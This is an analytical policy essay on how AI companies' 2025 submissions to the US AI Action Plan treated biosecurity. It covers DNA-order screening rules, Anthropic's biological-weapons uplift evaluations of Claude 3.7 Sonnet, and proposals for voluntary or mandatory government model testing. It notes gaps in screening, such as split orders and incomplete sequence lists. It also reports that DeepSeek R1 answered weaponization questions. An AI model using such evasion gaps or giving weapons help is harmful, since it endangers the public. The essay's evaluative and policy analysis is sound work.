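# Biosecurity requests in AI companies' submissions to the 2025 US AI Action Plan

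## The 2025 call for comments and the rules on ordering synthetic DNA

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what a new national plan for artificial intelligence should contain. More than ten thousand people and organisations answered, including the companies that build the most capable AI models. The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (the Action Plan), on 23 July 2025, with a section headed "Invest in Biosecurity". Biosecurity means keeping dangerous pathogens and toxins away from people who would misuse them, and much of the section concerns the checks that companies run before they make DNA to order and ship it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not asked for those checks in the comments they filed in March. They had cited biological weapons mainly as a reason for federal testing of what AI models can do in areas such as weapons development.

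### Two executive orders and a request for comments

President Biden brought the screening of DNA orders into federal AI policy on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Executive orders direct federal agencies, and a later president can revoke them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University identified biological risk in the order's sections on model evaluation, developers' reports to the government and the security of federal data. Developers of models trained on biological data had to report at a lower threshold of computing power than developers of general-purpose models. Section 4.4 dealt only with biological risk, and Section 4.4(b) covered synthetic DNA.

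Donald Trump revoked order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as he reported to Congress in a letter printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and his national security adviser 180 days, until 22 July, to submit an action plan for that policy. He also told them to review everything that agencies had done under order 14110. If they found that an action obstructed the new policy, the agency had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose to do so.

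Revoking order 14110 did not by itself undo what agencies had already set up following it. Two of the things that remained matter for the submissions: the federal conditions on buying synthetic DNA and the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI was a small office that the Commerce Department had created soon after the order within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

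AISI wrote guidelines for evaluating advanced AI and ran its own tests. It had no power to compel companies, so it worked through agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed one that gave it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of 2024, AISI and its British counterpart had published results of pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including tests of biological capabilities. Order 14179 does not mention the institute, so its future was uncertain while the companies were writing their submissions. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

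The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the consultation. On 6 February 2025 it published a request for information (RFI) in the Federal Register. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) invited public comments until 15 March. Each person or institution could file one submission of at most 15 pages, and it had to state that the government could reuse its contents in the plan "without attribution". Because the drafters could use a submission's text without crediting it, it is harder to tell who influenced the Action Plan. Similar wording in a submission and the plan could also have come from another source.

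OSTP listed the subjects it had in mind:

- hardware and chips, data centers, and energy;
- model development, open source, applications, and the explainability of model outputs;
- cybersecurity, data privacy, technical and safety standards, and "risks, regulation and governance";
- national security and defense, export controls, and international collaboration;
- research, education and workforce, competition, intellectual property, and procurement.

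The list of topics does not include biosecurity, biology or health. This omission is a weak explanation for a company's silence on DNA orders, because OSTP invited comment on "any relevant AI policy topic" and a company could have raised the subject under national security or risks. The request's framing may have mattered more. OSTP wrote that the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private AI development, and it blamed order 14110 for imposing such burdens. The existing conditions on buying synthetic DNA came from that order, so a company that defended them would have been defending part of what the president had just revoked.

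The government published the submissions on 24 April 2025, the date on NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* (2025). The office of NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networking, collected the replies. The White House (2025) announced "over 10,000" comments, and NITRD counted 10,068 after its staff had removed duplicates and replies that did not answer the request. *AI in every home*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, found some 755 from companies, nonprofits, state and local governments, professional bodies and academics, and more than 9,000 from individuals, nearly all of whom complained about AI developers' use of copyrighted work. The Action Plan does not deal with copyright, so the number of comments on a subject evidently did not decide what went into it. OSTP had promised only to take the comments "into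 consideration".

### How a seller checks an order

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, called nucleotides, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. DNA and RNA, a closely related molecule, are both nucleic acids. Nucleic acid synthesis means making either one to order from a written sequence, without an organism to copy it from. The product is called "synthetic DNA" here for short. A researcher who needs a particular gene sends its sequence to a synthesis company, which makes the strand and mails it to the researcher. Laboratories use these strands in basic research and to develop medicines and design diagnostic tests. Instead of ordering strands, some laboratories buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes short strands in-house.

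The same service could supply someone who wants to cause harm. CSET gives the examples of DNA that codes for a toxin and a gene that makes a pathogen more dangerous, and adds that a laboratory can rebuild some viruses completely from their genetic material. Older federal rules regulate who may hold, use or transfer a list of dangerous organisms and toxins, the "select agents", and the Commerce Department licenses exports of listed agents and genetic sequences. Those rules work best when the agent is a physical sample in a known laboratory. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that prepares for health emergencies, wrote in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) that synthesis "has removed the need to directly access the naturally occurring agents".

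The seller's first check is sequence screening, which compares the order with known dangerous sequences. In the standard method described by ASPR, software compares each stretch of 200 nucleotides in the order, both as DNA and as the protein it would encode, with a database of known sequences. ASPR calls the closest match the "Best Match". If it belongs to a select agent or to an agent on the export control list, the order contains a "sequence of concern", unless the sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism.

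To limit false alarms, the best-match rule has the seller flag a stretch of DNA only when its closest known match is a dangerous organism. Related organisms share a great deal of DNA, so flagging every resemblance to a pathogen would stop a lot of ordinary research. But the rule depends on lists of sequences of concern, and CSET warned that these lists are likely to be incomplete and that capable actors can evade them. ASPR accepted much of this criticism. It urged sellers to move towards screening for any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it comes from, and to cut the stretch they examine from 200 nucleotides to 50 within three years.

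The second check is customer verification, in which the seller establishes that buyers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate use for the product. For every order, the seller confirms the buyer's identity, including a contact name, institution and address. For an order with a sequence of concern, the seller also checks legitimacy. *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* is a guide for sellers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research centre on epidemics and biological threats. It says the seller has to confirm that the buyer belongs to a real institution and needs the material, and that the institution has legal standing and does work that could involve synthetic DNA. The seller also asks whether the buyer will pass the material on and, if so, checks the recipient too. Evidence can include publications, grant numbers, a research plan or the name of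 the institution's biosafety officer. The centre's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists warning signs, including a buyer who is evasive about affiliations or has no connection to the life sciences.

Many people whose orders match part of a dangerous pathogen's genome are developing a vaccine or a test for it, and the seller fills the order once it has confirmed this. If doubts remain, ASPR advises the seller to refuse the order and contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. The seller should keep records of orders, matches and decisions for at least three years.

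Both checks cover only the orders a seller receives. In a split order, a buyer divides a purchase among several sellers so that none of them sees the whole, and each may find nothing suspicious in its own part. Sellers are competitors, their customers' designs are commercial secrets, and no seller can search another's records. In 2023 ASPR encouraged sellers to develop secure ways of detecting such orders together while protecting privacy and intellectual property. It did not prescribe a method, and any method would require companies to share information they have good reasons to keep private.

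### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

For more than a decade the federal government only recommended these checks. In November 2009 HHS published a draft for comment, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), with the stated aim of reducing the risk that "individuals with ill intent" would exploit commercial synthesis. The final guidance, issued in October 2010, applied to double-stranded DNA, the paired form in which cells store their genes, of 200 base pairs or more. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, HHS was behind the industry, where companies had already organised screening among themselves. Most commercial sellers now commit to screening as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body.

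ASPR's October 2023 guidance replaced the 2010 text and extended coverage to RNA and single-stranded DNA. It addressed resellers, laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers as well as synthesis companies. CSET points out that neither version was binding or enforceable, although expert bodies, including the government's own biosecurity advisory board, had been recommending mandatory screening for many years.

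Order 14110, signed the same month, gave the advice some force. In section 4.4(b), Biden told OSTP to write a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. Within 180 days of the framework's release, every agency that funds life-science research had to require funding recipients to buy from compliant sellers. He also directed NIST to work with industry on technical standards, and the Department of Homeland Security to test how well screening worked and report on it every year.

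The executive order on AI covered DNA orders because AI might help a person with harmful intent. CSET distinguishes chatbots, which might help such a person gather information and plan, from biological design tools, which predict or design biological molecules and might help someone invent a new toxin or alter a known sequence so that it no longer matches the screening lists. Either way, the person would still need physical material, and someone can intervene when they try to buy it. OSTP (2024) accordingly described synthetic nucleic acids as a "critical control point". Screening would reduce the harm that a misused model could do without restricting AI companies' models, and the cost would fall on DNA sellers and their customers.

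OSTP issued the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (the 2024 Framework) on 29 April 2024. A seller that wanted to comply had to do six things:

1. attest publicly, or to the customer and the funding agency, that it follows the Framework;
2. screen orders for sequences of concern;
3. verify customers;
4. report suspicious orders;
5. keep records for at least three years;
6. protect its data and its customers' information.

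Makers of benchtop synthesizers had similar duties. The standard was to tighten from 13 October 2026. Sellers would then screen stretches of 50 nucleotides, look for pieces in one customer's separate orders that could be assembled, and try to cover harmful sequences from organisms outside the federal lists. The tightened standard covered multiple orders only when they were placed with the same seller. OSTP said that sellers' records might help to identify orders spread over several companies, and that joint efforts to do so "may become part of future adherence standards".

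In September 2024 OSTP revised the text. Sellers no longer had to verify the legitimacy of customers who ordered sequences that technically match a listed organism but pose no known risk. A responsible person now had to sign each attestation, which had to be updated yearly. The revision also gave researchers and their institutions a grace period until April 2025 (OSTP, 2024). Twist Bioscience (2024), a large DNA seller, signed its attestation on 16 September, stating that it screens orders and customers, reports potentially illegitimate orders and retains records. Compliance rested on statements like this one, and OSTP left independent audits to explore later.

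### Whom the 2024 Framework bound

The legal obligation applied to recipients of federal life-science funding. A university laboratory with a federal grant, for example, had to buy synthetic DNA and any benchtop synthesizer from a seller or maker that had attested. The seller had no direct duty, but it would lose those customers if it did not attest. Agency heads could grant case-by-case exceptions for health or national security reasons after consulting OSTP and the FBI.

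From 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025), the agencies that fund life-science research, including the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy, would require grant holders to use attesting sellers. At least one agency, the Department of Energy, acted earlier. Its *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), a letter to its contracting and grants officers dated 22 November 2024, took effect immediately and required them to add the requirement to new life-science awards within 30 days. Grant holders also had to pass the requirement on to any partner they funded with the money.

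The Framework placed no obligation on companies using private capital, foundation-funded laboratories or private individuals, and a seller that served only such customers could ignore it. The later argument over screening is mainly about how much this gap matters. CSET judged that the funding condition would cover most biological research but not a lone malicious actor, who would have no federal grant or would not use it for malicious work. It concluded that only legislation requiring universal screening would address that case.

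The rule may still lead to screening of orders placed without federal funds. A seller that installs screening to keep its university customers may well screen everyone, and Twist's attestation does not distinguish between buyers by source of funds. Johns Hopkins advised institutions with any federal life-science funding to buy only from attesting sellers, regardless of which funds they used, and OSTP expected other research funders to adopt the rule as well. These factors increase the number of screened orders, but a determined buyer needs to find only one seller that does not screen.

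While the RFI was open, from 6 February to 15 March 2025, agencies had adopted the Framework, but its general start date was still some weeks away. The order behind it had been revoked, and the president's advisers were reviewing everything done under that order. A submission could ask the White House to keep the Framework, extend it to buyers without federal money, or drop it. Nine days after the requirement fell due, Trump told agencies to revise or replace the Framework in Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025 on the safety of biological research (EO 14292). In September 2026, ASPR was still announcing on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that they would do so.

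## Anthropic's submission: biological weapons as the case for government testing

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, did not ask the White House to keep, extend or drop the 2024 Framework. It filed its submission on 6 March 2025, nine days before the deadline, and used ten of the fifteen pages allowed. Anthropic also published a summary of the six areas it covered:

1. national security testing, meaning a federal capacity to evaluate American and foreign AI models;
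2. tighter export controls on advanced chips;
3. better security at AI laboratories, with help from the intelligence agencies;
4. 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027;
5. faster adoption of AI across the federal government;
6. better official data on how AI affects jobs and businesses.

Anthropic mentions biological weapons only in the submission's section on testing. It mentions biology in one other place, as a discipline in which it expected future AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners.

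### From biological weapons to federal testing

Anthropic began by forecasting that "powerful AI" would arrive as early as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that had the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could work on a task for days or weeks. It also expected "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years, particularly in fields with security implications such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

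Anthropic then cited its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as evidence that the change had begun. The model, released ten days earlier, showed "concerning improvements in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development", which Anthropic said it had found in internal tests and validated in exercises with the American and British AI institutes. It expected many other systems to follow, because research on scaling laws finds that models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power.

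The other example was DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese company had released for anyone to download earlier that year. Anthropic reported that R1 answered most of its questions about turning biological agents into weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. Anthropic concluded that the federal government must be able to assess any powerful AI system, "foreign or domestic", for national security uses and misuses.

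Anthropic's submission uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as evidence of what models can do and R1 as evidence about whether developers make their models refuse. Anthropic needed both to argue for government testing, because a company that tests and restricts its own models has no control over a rival that does neither.

Anthropic has said elsewhere that biology worries it more than fraud or malware because a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and because advances in biotechnology may have lowered the material barriers to an attack. Screening DNA orders would help restrict access to the necessary materials, but the submission's proposals on biological risk dealt only with AI models.

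### What the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet measured

The evidence for the claim about Claude is in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the testing report it published with the model. Anthropic assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL) on its own scale, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities. A model crosses the ASL-3 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such a weapon.

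The most direct test measured "uplift", how much a model helps people beyond what they can do without it. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%, so scores were about 2.1 times as high with the model. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 80% would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and it regarded an uplift of up to 2.8 times as an acceptable risk. One employee scored 91%, but no participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

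Anthropic also gave the model four sets of questions and tasks:

| Test | Result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 13 linked tasks imitating the acquisition of a virus, developed with SecureBio and Deloitte | 69.7% | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% indicates it |
| Virology questions with images, from SecureBio | Above the human baseline | Expert level in every subfield |
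| 33 questions on biological weapons, graded by outside experts | Better than specialists on 17 | Equal to or better than specialists on more than 80% (27 of 33) |
| Laboratory skills questions, from FutureHouse | Slightly above the previous model | Human level on all four parts |

These results are weaker evidence of "improvements" than the submission's wording suggests, at least when Claude 3.7 Sonnet is compared with its predecessor, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models performed about equally well in the planning trials, the virology questions and the weapons questions. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the new model over three days, found it sometimes more accurate, though it still made errors that would have prevented success. The progress is clearer over a longer period. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that Claude went within a year from trailing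 leading virologists on SecureBio's test to comfortably beating them.

None of this showed that the model could help someone carry out an attack. Anthropic called written plans "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, in which an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. It was unsure how much the practical skill matters. It kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2 but warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. On 19 March, 13 days after filing the submission, Anthropic wrote that current models fell short of posing "substantially elevated risks to national security" and could not reliably guide a novice through key practical steps. The submission cites the system card in a footnote but omits its finding that the model was below the company's own threshold.

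The warning about the next model proved accurate in that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the risk, and it released Claude Opus 4 later in 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the companies' tests gave no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It thought this was largely because the tests reveal so little, and it considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified.

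Outsiders cannot check the claim that government testers "validated" the findings. According to the system card, both institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release, and Anthropic drew on their analysis in choosing the safety level. But the card does not include their results, and the submission's footnote for the claim leads to the June 2024 announcement of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

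### What Anthropic disclosed about DeepSeek R1

Anthropic has published far less about its test of DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the test a month before the submission in a podcast interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025). He said the company checks whether models can produce information about biological weapons that is not on Google or easy to find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against doing so and did worse than basically any other model the company had tested. He did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", but said they might be later that year or the next. Anthropic similarly wrote in its submission that DeepSeek did not itself demonstrate abilities directly relevant to national security.

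Neither account gives the number of questions, the share that R1 answered, the scores of other models or any expert judgement of whether the answers were right. The accounts also differ slightly. In February Amodei spoke of no blocks at all, while in March the company wrote that R1 had answered "most" questions. The claim therefore rests on Anthropic's word about a competitor. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that R1 would answer such questions, not that its answers were correct.

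R1 is still a good example of why a government might want its own testers. Officials can download such a model and examine it without the developer's permission, but they cannot withdraw it if they find something dangerous, because anyone may already have a copy. In Lawfare, the researcher who had led OpenAI's work on dangerous capabilities asked what would happen once a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" was widely available.

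### The four requests and the condition for mandatory testing

Anthropic asked the administration to do four things:

- preserve AISI in the Commerce Department and build on the agreements it had signed with AI companies;
- direct NIST to develop national security evaluations and a protocol for systematic testing, in consultation with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and in partnership with AI developers;
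- give the government access to the classified computing, both cloud-based and on its own premises, that thorough evaluations require;
- build a federal team with expertise in both national security and AI to look for vulnerabilities and assess models already in use.

The first request was urgent, because AISI's future was still in doubt. The nuclear field offers the clearest example of the need for classified computing. Since February 2024 Anthropic has partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy. The agency evaluates Claude in a classified environment and gives the company only high-level results. Government biologists working with sensitive information about weapons would face similar constraints.

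Anthropic proposed no budget for the four requests, and none of them would require a company to hand over a model. Jones (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that government testing "wouldn't change much for Anthropic", which had already volunteered Claude 3.5 Sonnet for it.

Anthropic wrote that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them, and that the government must first be able to produce and weigh that evidence. It did not say what evidence would be enough, who would decide, or what would happen to a model that performed badly.

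A footnote to "required" cites Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, which urged governments to act within eighteen months. It proposed requiring companies to publish safety policies and risk evaluations for each new generation of models, with some way of verifying what they published. These requirements did not depend on further evidence of danger. In the submission, Anthropic asked the administration only to "encourage" companies to share such information. In a statement soon afterwards, however, it noted that companies were still not required to have a safety policy or publish their tests, and said governments could improve transparency in a "light-touch way".

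Anthropic did not ask for DNA order screening, customer verification or biodefense spending in its submission. The submission was five pages under the limit and covered topics beyond AI models, including proposed changes to Census Bureau surveys and power line permits. When the Action Plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, but the ones on DNA orders do not.

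In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that covered the subjects missing from its submission. The framework would require DNA sellers and makers of benchtop synthesizers to screen sequences and to verify customers who order sequences of concern. It also called for investment in detecting outbreaks, stockpiling respirators and developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. Amodei signed a joint letter with other heads of AI companies the same year.

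### Testing without power to act on the results

The main criticism of the submission was that it asked for too little. *What AI companies want from Trump*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, described its proposals for reducing risk as "nothing particularly stringent". Commenting on a repost of Anthropic's announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that the company had dealt only with misuse and ignored accidents. The reader wanted developers to change what they build, "not just testing it afterwards", and compared the necessary measures to seatbelts and a speed limit. The speaker in *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought a serious plan would include mandatory testing for CBRN risks.

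The criticism is strongest on what happens after a test. A test can reduce risk if someone has to act on the result. Anthropic had committed to tying its safeguards to test results, and its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet led the company to speed up work on software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The submission proposed nothing comparable for the government. Under its four requests, AISI could have found that an unreleased model gave real help with a biological weapon and still had no power to delay the release. Mandatory testing would have covered companies that refuse to cooperate, but it would not have given officials that power either.

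Anthropic argued that the government needed to be able to gather its own evidence before it could decide whether to require testing. Amodei similarly told Schneider that people who want to pause AI development should make it their "number one task" to produce compelling evidence of danger. Anthropic had also warned in October 2024 that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the regulation that was needed.

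This is a reasonable argument for building federal expertise first, and Anthropic's own results, which were below its threshold, did not prove an emergency. But the argument is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's forecast that powerful AI could arrive in late 2026, which would have left the government less than two years to hire testers, collect evidence, agree on what it meant and pass a law. Companies that did not volunteer their models might also be slow to provide evidence. By June 2026, Anthropic no longer made required testing conditional on new evidence. Its framework called for mandatory tests and independent evaluators, and set out ways for a government agency to block or deter the release of unsafe models.

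## OpenAI's and Google's submissions: voluntary testing and federal preemption

OpenAI and Google filed their submissions on 13 March 2025, a week after Anthropic and two days before the deadline. Like Anthropic, they wanted federal experts to be able to test advanced AI models for dangers that include biological weapons. They proposed only voluntary testing, whereas Anthropic wanted testing to become compulsory if evidence of critical risks emerged. Both companies also asked for federal law to override, or preempt, state laws on "frontier" models, the most capable systems at any given time. Preemption was not among Anthropic's six areas.

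### OpenAI's exchange of access for legal protection

Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed its 15-page submission. It covers state regulation, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, and OpenAI presented all five as ways of staying ahead of China. The submission refers to biological weapons only once, through the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI wanted the government to help companies reduce the national security risks that frontier models make worse, and gave "cyber" and "CBRN" as examples. The announcement that OpenAI (2025) published the same day does not include these examples.

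OpenAI began its submission's section on preemption by citing the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced since January 2025. It argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies, and that states could enforce such rules more easily against them than against Chinese companies. It proposed a "tightly-scoped" partnership between the federal government and the industry instead. The Commerce Department and the president's AI adviser would oversee the partnership, perhaps through a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute. Companies would have a single "front door" to all the federal agencies that deal with national security and economic competitiveness.

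Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Those that did would keep the government informed about the risks and abilities of their models, and agencies would set up testing facilities on their own secure premises. Officials would also compare American systems with those of competitors, check foreign models for back doors, and coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and protecting them from misuse. In return, the companies would receive:

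- classified threat intelligence, and tools for reducing national security risks;
- easier routes to government contracts, including national security projects;
- strong protection for any information they shared;
- fewer barriers to their own internal work in areas related to national security;
- liability protections, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security".

OpenAI did not explain how any of this would apply to biology. Threat intelligence could plausibly help a company decide what its model should refuse to answer. Intelligence agencies may know which pathogen a hostile group wants or which practical step the group has been unable to complete, and a company has no other way to find out. OpenAI also did not name the barriers to internal work. Elsewhere in the submission, it complained that a facility clearance, the approval a company needs for classified work,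 can take a year or longer. A company that wanted to test its model against classified information about weapons would face the same wait.

OpenAI had proposed a similar exchange before the White House asked for comments. In *AI in America* (2025), a policy blueprint from January that was updated in February, the company asked the government to share its expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to help companies use classified computing clusters for evaluations. Companies that worked with the government on testing would in return be exempt from state rules on the types of risk that the national security agencies handled.

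The blueprint therefore exempted developers only from state rules on the risks that federal agencies had tested for. If agencies tested a model for help with biological weapons, its developer would be exempt from state rules on that danger but not from, for example, a state law on discrimination in hiring. OpenAI was less careful in its March submission. The preemption clause still refers to frontier model security and gives as its example California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large models that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. But the section opens by offering companies relief from all 781 bills. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the measures that states were considering covered subjects ranging from deepfakes to bias. A partnership to test for national security risks is no reason to override a state law on deepfakes.

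Lehane was blunter in interviews, telling Insurance Journal that part of the incentive for volunteering should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be far worse than federal oversight. He told Axios (2025) that the reimagined institute could test models in exchange for protection from dozens of state laws. Axios contrasted this with May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an AI licensing agency and independent audits. Lehane explained the change by saying that companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with how they released their products, and that missing the opportunity might now be the biggest risk.

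OpenAI would have given up little under these terms, because AISI already had access to its major new models under their 2024 agreement. Protection from state law, however, would have been a substantial gain. The offer made more sense for developers without such an agreement.

OpenAI also raised different concerns about DeepSeek than Anthropic, which had cited R1's answers about biological weapons. OpenAI complained that DeepSeek's models more readily gave instructions for identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and that the Chinese government could force the company to manipulate its models. Addressing these concerns would not require a federal team that understands pathogens.

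OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The White House could have set up the front door by itself, but it could not have given companies the legal protection they were supposed to receive for using it. When President Trump announced later that year that he would preempt state AI laws by executive order, National Law Review commented that OpenAI might already have undermined the legal basis for doing so.

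### Google's two requests on CBRN risks

Google's 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) includes a summary that groups its proposals under investment in AI, government use of AI, and "pro-innovation" policies abroad. The summary does not mention biological weapons, but it asks for "protocols and benchmarks" for the potential risks of frontier systems. In the full text, Google argued that policymakers had for too long paid disproportionate attention to AI's risks, and it named CBRN dangers in two requests.

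Google asked the government to move quickly to encourage partnerships with the national laboratories for research in science, cybersecurity and CBRN risks. These are federal research centres that also work on nuclear weapons and other security problems. Google did not suggest a budget, a particular laboratory or a research question. In the same paragraph, it asked the government to make it easier for national security agencies to use commercial computing and storage, which Google sells.

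The other request is closer to Anthropic's. Google thought it "particularly valuable" for the government to develop and keep the ability to evaluate frontier models where it has unique expertise, and it listed national security, CBRN issues and cybersecurity. It suggested that the Commerce Department and NIST lead on four tasks:

1. creating voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks;
2. writing guidelines for responsible scaling and security;
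3. researching safety benchmarks and safeguards, including "tamper-proofing";
4. helping to build a private sector that evaluates AI models.

Responsible scaling means that a developer ties its safeguards to its models' abilities, as Anthropic does with its AI Safety Levels. Tamper-proofing is meant to stop people who have their own copy of a model from removing its safeguards, and it would matter most for models that anyone can download, such as R1. A private evaluation sector would give companies more outside testers like SecureBio and Deloitte, which both worked on Anthropic's biological tests. These tasks would help the government learn more about biological risks and give companies more guidance, but a company could ignore the results without breaking any rule.

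Google also proposed an international norm of "home government" testing. The developer of a model with capabilities critical to national security would show that it was working with its own government on narrow, scientifically rigorous assessments. Participating countries would accept the result, an approach Google summed up as "test once, run everywhere". For example, if American officials had tested whether a Google model could help with biological weapons, an allied country would let Google sell it there without another government test. Google said it was concerned that foreign governments might demand "duplicative pre-deployment testing" as a condition of entering their markets.

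There is a reasonable security argument for this arrangement. Few people can judge whether a model's advice on making a weapon is correct, and governments are reluctant to share the classified knowledge behind such judgements. One thorough test may also be more useful than several superficial ones. The scheme would give companies a reason to volunteer for American tests, since cooperating at home would open markets abroad.

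The drawback is that a mistake by the home government's testers would carry over to every country that relied on them, and officials in those countries might not be able to examine the test. When the American and British institutes both tested the same models in 2024, each had a chance to notice what the other had missed. Under Google's norm, a second country could allow a model onto its market without running its own test. The norm would also do little about R1, which comes from China, because Google wanted to build the arrangement with "aligned countries" and because people can download R1 without a government first allowing it onto the market.

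Separately from its request on testing, Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models", calling the matter "properly a federal prerogative". It wanted a single national framework focused on protecting national security but did not say what the framework would require of companies.

Google argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or end users, because they often cannot see how other companies use their models. If a person planned an attack with a product that another company had built on a Google model, this principle would shield Google from liability, even though Google had trained the model and designed its original safeguards. Google also opposed compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. The concern about adversaries is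 serious in biology, since a published list of the dangerous questions that a model answers would help an attacker. But outsiders need some information about tests to check a company's claims.

Google wrote more about biology as a field that AI would help. It cited its researchers' Nobel Prize for AI that predicts protein structures, and asked for federal prize competitions to apply AI to unsolved problems in the life sciences. The submission does not mention the possible misuse of biological design tools, a category that includes protein prediction.

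### How the two proposals differ

Both companies wanted testing to be voluntary, but Google opposed mandatory requirements more broadly. OpenAI described a partnership that companies could choose to join. Google wanted the evaluations themselves to be voluntary and added, in a passage about foreign regulation, that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. Unlike Anthropic, neither company described circumstances in which testing should become mandatory. None of the three companies said what should happen to a model that did badly in a test.

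The companies differed more on what developers would receive in return for testing. OpenAI proposed protection from state rules only for developers that joined the partnership. Google asked for preemption without conditions, so a company would have been exempt from state laws on frontier models even if no government had ever tested its models. Under Google's proposal, the only benefit of taking part would have been easier access to foreign markets. OpenAI's proposal therefore gave companies a clearer reason to submit to domestic testing.

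Google wrote slightly more about biology than OpenAI did. It spelled out the CBRN categories and recognised that the government knows things about these weapons that companies do not. OpenAI used the abbreviation as an example of a risk companies would like help with. Neither company described a biological threat or reported a test result, whereas Anthropic opened its argument for testing with both.

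Neither company asked for DNA order screening, customer verification or biodefense funding, or took a position on the 2024 Framework. Neither cost nor lack of space explains the omission well. DNA sellers and their customers would have paid for screening. Google left three pages unused, and OpenAI, which filled all 15, included proposals to change tax-favoured education savings plans and speed up the supply of gas turbines. Both companies wrote about biological weapons only in connection with AI models and the government's dealings with their developers.

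### The case for one expert federal body

The best argument for pairing testing with preemption is that states cannot do the most important tests. Judging whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon requires knowing which information is dangerous, and some of that knowledge is classified. Lehane made this argument in a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025 that asked California to accept federal and international safety commitments as compliance with its own rules. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds (2025) attacked the letter almost line by line but conceded that California should not run its own tests against classified biological threats.

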